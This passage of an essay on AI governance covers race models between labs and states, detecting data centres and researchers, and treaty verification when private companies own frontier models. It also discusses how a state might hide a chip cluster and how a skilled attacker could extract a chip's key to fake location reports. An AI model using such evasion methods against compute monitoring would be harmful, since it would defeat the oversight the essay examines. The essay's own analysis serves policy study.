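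Regulators have much less power abroad. If the two companies are in different countries and only one government requires total safety, the other company's best reply is a safety level of about 0.82, with which it wins two races out of three. The risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. The regulated company's expected score also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33. It wins less often, but disaster is less likely because its rival no longer has to cut so many corners to keep up.

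That result holds only if the rival responds. If the rival keeps its safety at 0.5, it wins seven races in eight, and the regulated side's expected score drops to 0.125. People who object that regulating American companies would hand the race to China are therefore partly right. The regulated company loses ground, but whether the country is worse off depends on how Chinese companies respond to their advantage.

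The model is very simple, and Miles Brundage pointed out some of its weaknesses in 2015 in a guest comment for *Superintelligence 28*, a later post in Grace's reading group. He noted that firms already ran arms races as part of ordinary business. He also doubted that safety and speed always conflict, since customers might reward careful companies and some useful systems might need safety work to function at all. This second objection is stronger for companies than for states, because a company with an unreliable AI system loses sales long before anyone builds AGI. It is weaker if the most dangerous behaviour appears only in systems that nobody has bought yet.

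Newer models let competitors adjust their choices over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances. The paper starts from Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Firms are more likely to hold back if safety research moves faster, if the danger is greater and if they care more about the future. But a race is still possible even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI's maximum speed of development. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed, which is broadly in line with the 2013 model.

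Some theorists still model the race as one between countries. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), two states each choose between a moratorium, with total safety, and a race, with safety set at 0.85. If the race ends safely, the loser's loss depends on how much the winner gains, which has roughly the same effect as enmity in the older model. The paper argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. This can be true even if companies build AGI, provided that each government can make its companies stop, which no American government has tried to do.

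### Finding the projects

Bostrom's advice on monitoring depended on a technical assumption about the builder. In the passage that Carrigan criticised, Bostrom wrote that a project to emulate a brain would need a lot of physical equipment and would be relatively easy to watch, whereas AI research "requires only a personal computer" and people could do some of the theory with pen and paper. He added in the book that an ordinary software company could serve as a front, and that only highly skilled people reading the code could tell what the code was really for.

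This was reasonable in 2014, two years after three researchers won ImageNet with two graphics cards. Training has since become much more like the brain emulation he contrasted it with. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips, along with the power and cooling to run them, and these are hard to hide.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how easily data centres of different sizes can be detected. A site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and would fit in a building of 2,000 square metres. But it needs large chilling plants or arrays of cooling towers, which a satellite can pick out, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of ordinary size have a cooling tower. At the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and the equivalent of 100 fits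 in a 12-metre container. An automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the four smaller ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten also used Epoch AI's chip ownership figures, in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips had been traced to a company. They think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. A determined government could hide a cluster of 10,000 chips among those, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000, though hiding one that large would be difficult. Their 10,000-chip limit comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

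Large AI projects are easier to detect because companies do most of the building. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) observed that companies often announce where their big data centres are, because they are proud of them and want local support. They also apply for building permits and buy chips from a handful of suppliers. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes almost all the advanced processors, and only three firms make the specialised memory they use. A secret military project would avoid the publicity, but it would still need the chips. Bostrom's assumption is therefore close to the opposite of the truth for the largest training runs.

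The concern that AI could be developed undetected on a personal computer holds up much better for research into new methods than for training leading models, although the research may take a small rack of servers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the new methods used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s cost $200,000 to $300,000, which companies and states can easily afford but most hobbyists cannot. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of this size.

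Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need a big cluster to learn which ones still work. Monitoring big clusters would slow this research. But better methods also reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, and each improvement brings the work closer to a size too small for satellites to detect.

Watching researchers instead may be more practical, as Bostrom also saw. He thought most of the capable people would not be too hard to identify, since they publish papers, attend conferences and know one another. Scher puts the number who matter in the tens of thousands. His 28 possible measures include interviews, auditors stationed inside laboratories, and whistleblower rewards like those of the US financial regulator, which has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Bostrom had hoped for reliable lie detectors. The CIA and the NSA require their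 staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have still not shown that these work for screening.

AI systems now do a growing share of the research, which could undo much of the advantage of monitoring people. Anyone can copy a capable program, and it does not attend conferences as human researchers do. But few people would object on privacy grounds if inspectors read everything that an AI system at a declared laboratory wrote.

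### Treaties when companies own the models

McGinnis, Shulman and Armstrong all used nuclear weapons as the main comparison when they asked whether states could agree to limit AI. Scher pointed out in 2025 that the comparison is difficult because governments own and operate nuclear weapons, while private companies do most AI work. A president who agrees to scrap warheads can order the armed forces to do it, but stopping a training run means making Google or Anthropic comply, and these companies have shareholders, lawyers and customers.

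The difficulty is real, but some treaties already cover things that private firms make. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, which companies produced and which were destroying the ozone layer. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. It also allows a state to demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, though none has done so. In each case, the government signs the treaty and then binds its companies by law.

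These industries were much smaller. Scher put the CFC market at about $10 billion when governments negotiated the protocol, compared with a stock-market value of $4 trillion for Nvidia alone. The first figure is a year's sales and the second is a firm's total value, but the four big American technology companies also expect to spend more than twenty times the CFC market on equipment in 2026, after adjusting for inflation. Companies with that much at stake will lobby hard against a treaty, and a government that wants their tax revenue may listen.

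In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026), the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare in advance any training run above a certain size. National law would require laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large clusters to keep records that nobody could alter unnoticed. A joint body would check the records against chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong.

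Inspections to check whether a training run stayed under the limit might also reveal how a leading laboratory organises its work and how quickly the country could mobilise its chips in a crisis. Daley compares AI with biotechnology, where the same vat can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. If governments respond by restricting access, more doubt remains about cheating, and opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand more intrusive checks. In 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to police a ban on nuclear tests, and Khrushchev offered three. They settled on a treaty that did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

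Private ownership makes verification harder than it was for warheads, because each state has to confirm that the other is enforcing the rules on its own companies. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how Washington and Beijing would do this. Scher hopes for some international check on domestic enforcement but expects it to be difficult. The Chinese government's control over its companies would make compliance easier to order, but Americans would find it no easier to verify.

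The technical tools are also unfinished. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a longer paper that Scher co-wrote, inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips almost immediately. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but a skilled attacker could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake the reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the main treaty proposals all depend on tools that do not yet exist at the necessary standard. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record what goes into and out of a declared cluster, but does not attempt to find undeclared ones.

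Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states already deter one another from bidding for AI dominance, because a rival could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or bomb its data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Although this deterrence is between states, they say that several AI Manhattan Projects are already under way and that powerful corporations are paying for them.

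In nuclear deterrence, the government that receives the threat controls the weapons. Here Beijing would threaten Washington over something that OpenAI was doing, and Washington might not know how far OpenAI had got. The data centres at risk also run ordinary services for millions of customers, so an attack on one would look like an attack on the civilian economy. Deterrence could still work, but only if the threatened government can see what its companies are doing and can halt it. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend more openness about data centres, which would help with the first condition.

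### When the leader is a company

Bostrom left open whether a state or a private project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world. He listed expropriation, special taxes and a forced break-up under competition law among the things that might hold a leader back. These would pose little risk to a national project, so a company starts with more obstacles.

He examined the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as his historical case. Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann were among those who argued for threatening or attacking the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The decision belonged to the president, who already commanded the bombers. A company with a similar lead would have no army and would be subject to its government's police. It could dominate the world only with that government's help or after becoming strong enough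 to ignore it.

Katja Grace's reading group discussed how large a lead this would take. Christiano estimated there that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this unlikely, since a small group with a new technology usually sells it and others catch up. A 10,000-fold gain on $1 billion is $10 trillion, and a company with Amazon's capital budget for 2026 would reach that figure with a gain of about 45-fold. His estimate is therefore less reassuring now, although a 45-fold gain is still enormous and Amazon's rivals have grown too.

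The other half of his argument has held up. Companies have sold their models, and competitors have learned from them. Bostrom had warned that a follower who fell too far behind might not understand the leader's advances, and that a leader might keep its ideas from leaking. A company that kept its best model for internal use would move towards that situation, because rivals could not train on the model's answers.

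Employees are a further check. Bostrom imagined a hundred conspirators about to seize power. If sixty of them can shut out forty, then thirty-five of the sixty can shut out twenty-five, and so on, so everyone has some reason to keep to the established rules. A company's staff have the same reason, and they can also resign or go to the press, as Google employees did over Project Maven. Bostrom noted that a single AI system would have no such internal conflicts, so this check weakens as a company hands more of its work to AI.

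Ordinary law is probably enough to restrain a company whose lead is small and visible. It would fail against a company that had gone far ahead before officials noticed, and officials in 2026 learn about unreleased models largely from the companies. The most likely holder of a decisive strategic advantage is therefore a company and its government together, with no written terms between them. Early writers who pictured a state disarming its rivals would need to add an earlier stage, in which the state finds out what the company has built and either bargains with it or overrules it.

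### Collaboration and openness

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended that competitors collaborate to prevent the kind of race he, Armstrong and Shulman had modelled. He expected collaboration to bring more safety, slower progress, less conflict and a fairer division of the benefits. According to *Superintelligence 28*, he also thought that an international project might need almost impossible levels of security, including near-total isolation. He advised competitors to start collaborating early, while nobody knew who would gain most from working alone.

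That moment has passed. The leading companies know that they are leading, and a government that wanted to join an international project could contribute money, chips and permission, but no leading model of its own. His precedents, the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider, also fit badly. He acknowledged that states had joined forces on those mainly to share the cost, whereas investors are already paying for AI.

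Bostrom's proposals have changed as private companies have taken the lead. In 2025 he tentatively preferred his plan for worldwide share ownership to an AI version of the Manhattan Project, CERN or Intelsat. He noted that no international body was running a leading AGI project and that, as far as the public knew, no national government was either. He hopes that foreign governments and investors who own part of the leading company will have less reason to race against it, which would mean lower enmity in the 2013 model.

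Others still want a joint project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes one with a monopoly on AGI development, to stop the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. It draws heavily on Intelsat, the consortium that the United States and its partners set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat is a more useful precedent than the space station, since a private company, Comsat, held the American share. But governments founded Intelsat before a commercial satellite industry existed. An AGI project with a monopoly would have to absorb or close companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars each.

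One piece of the 2014 advice, Bostrom's "common good principle", can be adopted as readily by a company as by a state. Under it, people would develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ideals. A company can back the principle with a windfall clause, a promise to give away part of any extreme profits. If the promise were credible, competitors would lose less by coming second and so have less reason to cut corners. A court could also enforce a contract against a company more easily than anyone could enforce a pledge against a great power.

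By 2017 Bostrom was writing about companies directly. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he noted that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly published their research, partly because the best young researchers wanted to make a name for themselves and preferred employers who let them publish. He thought this openness was mostly good in the short run. He worried about the period just before advanced AI, when sharing code and scientific ideas could make the race so close that no competitor could slow down for a safety measure without falling behind.

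In the race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, so halving the lead also halves the precautions. Later events fit his account fairly well. Chinese companies built on methods that American laboratories had published, and the leading American companies now share much less.

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a developer's goals was desirable in the long run as well, and he wanted outsiders to be able to help with safety work and supervise a project's plans. He was less sure about openness on capabilities. The 2013 model counts against it, since teams in that model take the most care when they don't know about capabilities. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to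 keep to a slower pace, because a firm that has agreed to slow down needs to see that its rival has too. Publishing every advance probably adds to the danger while companies are still racing, but companies that want to stop racing would have to let someone check how far each has got.
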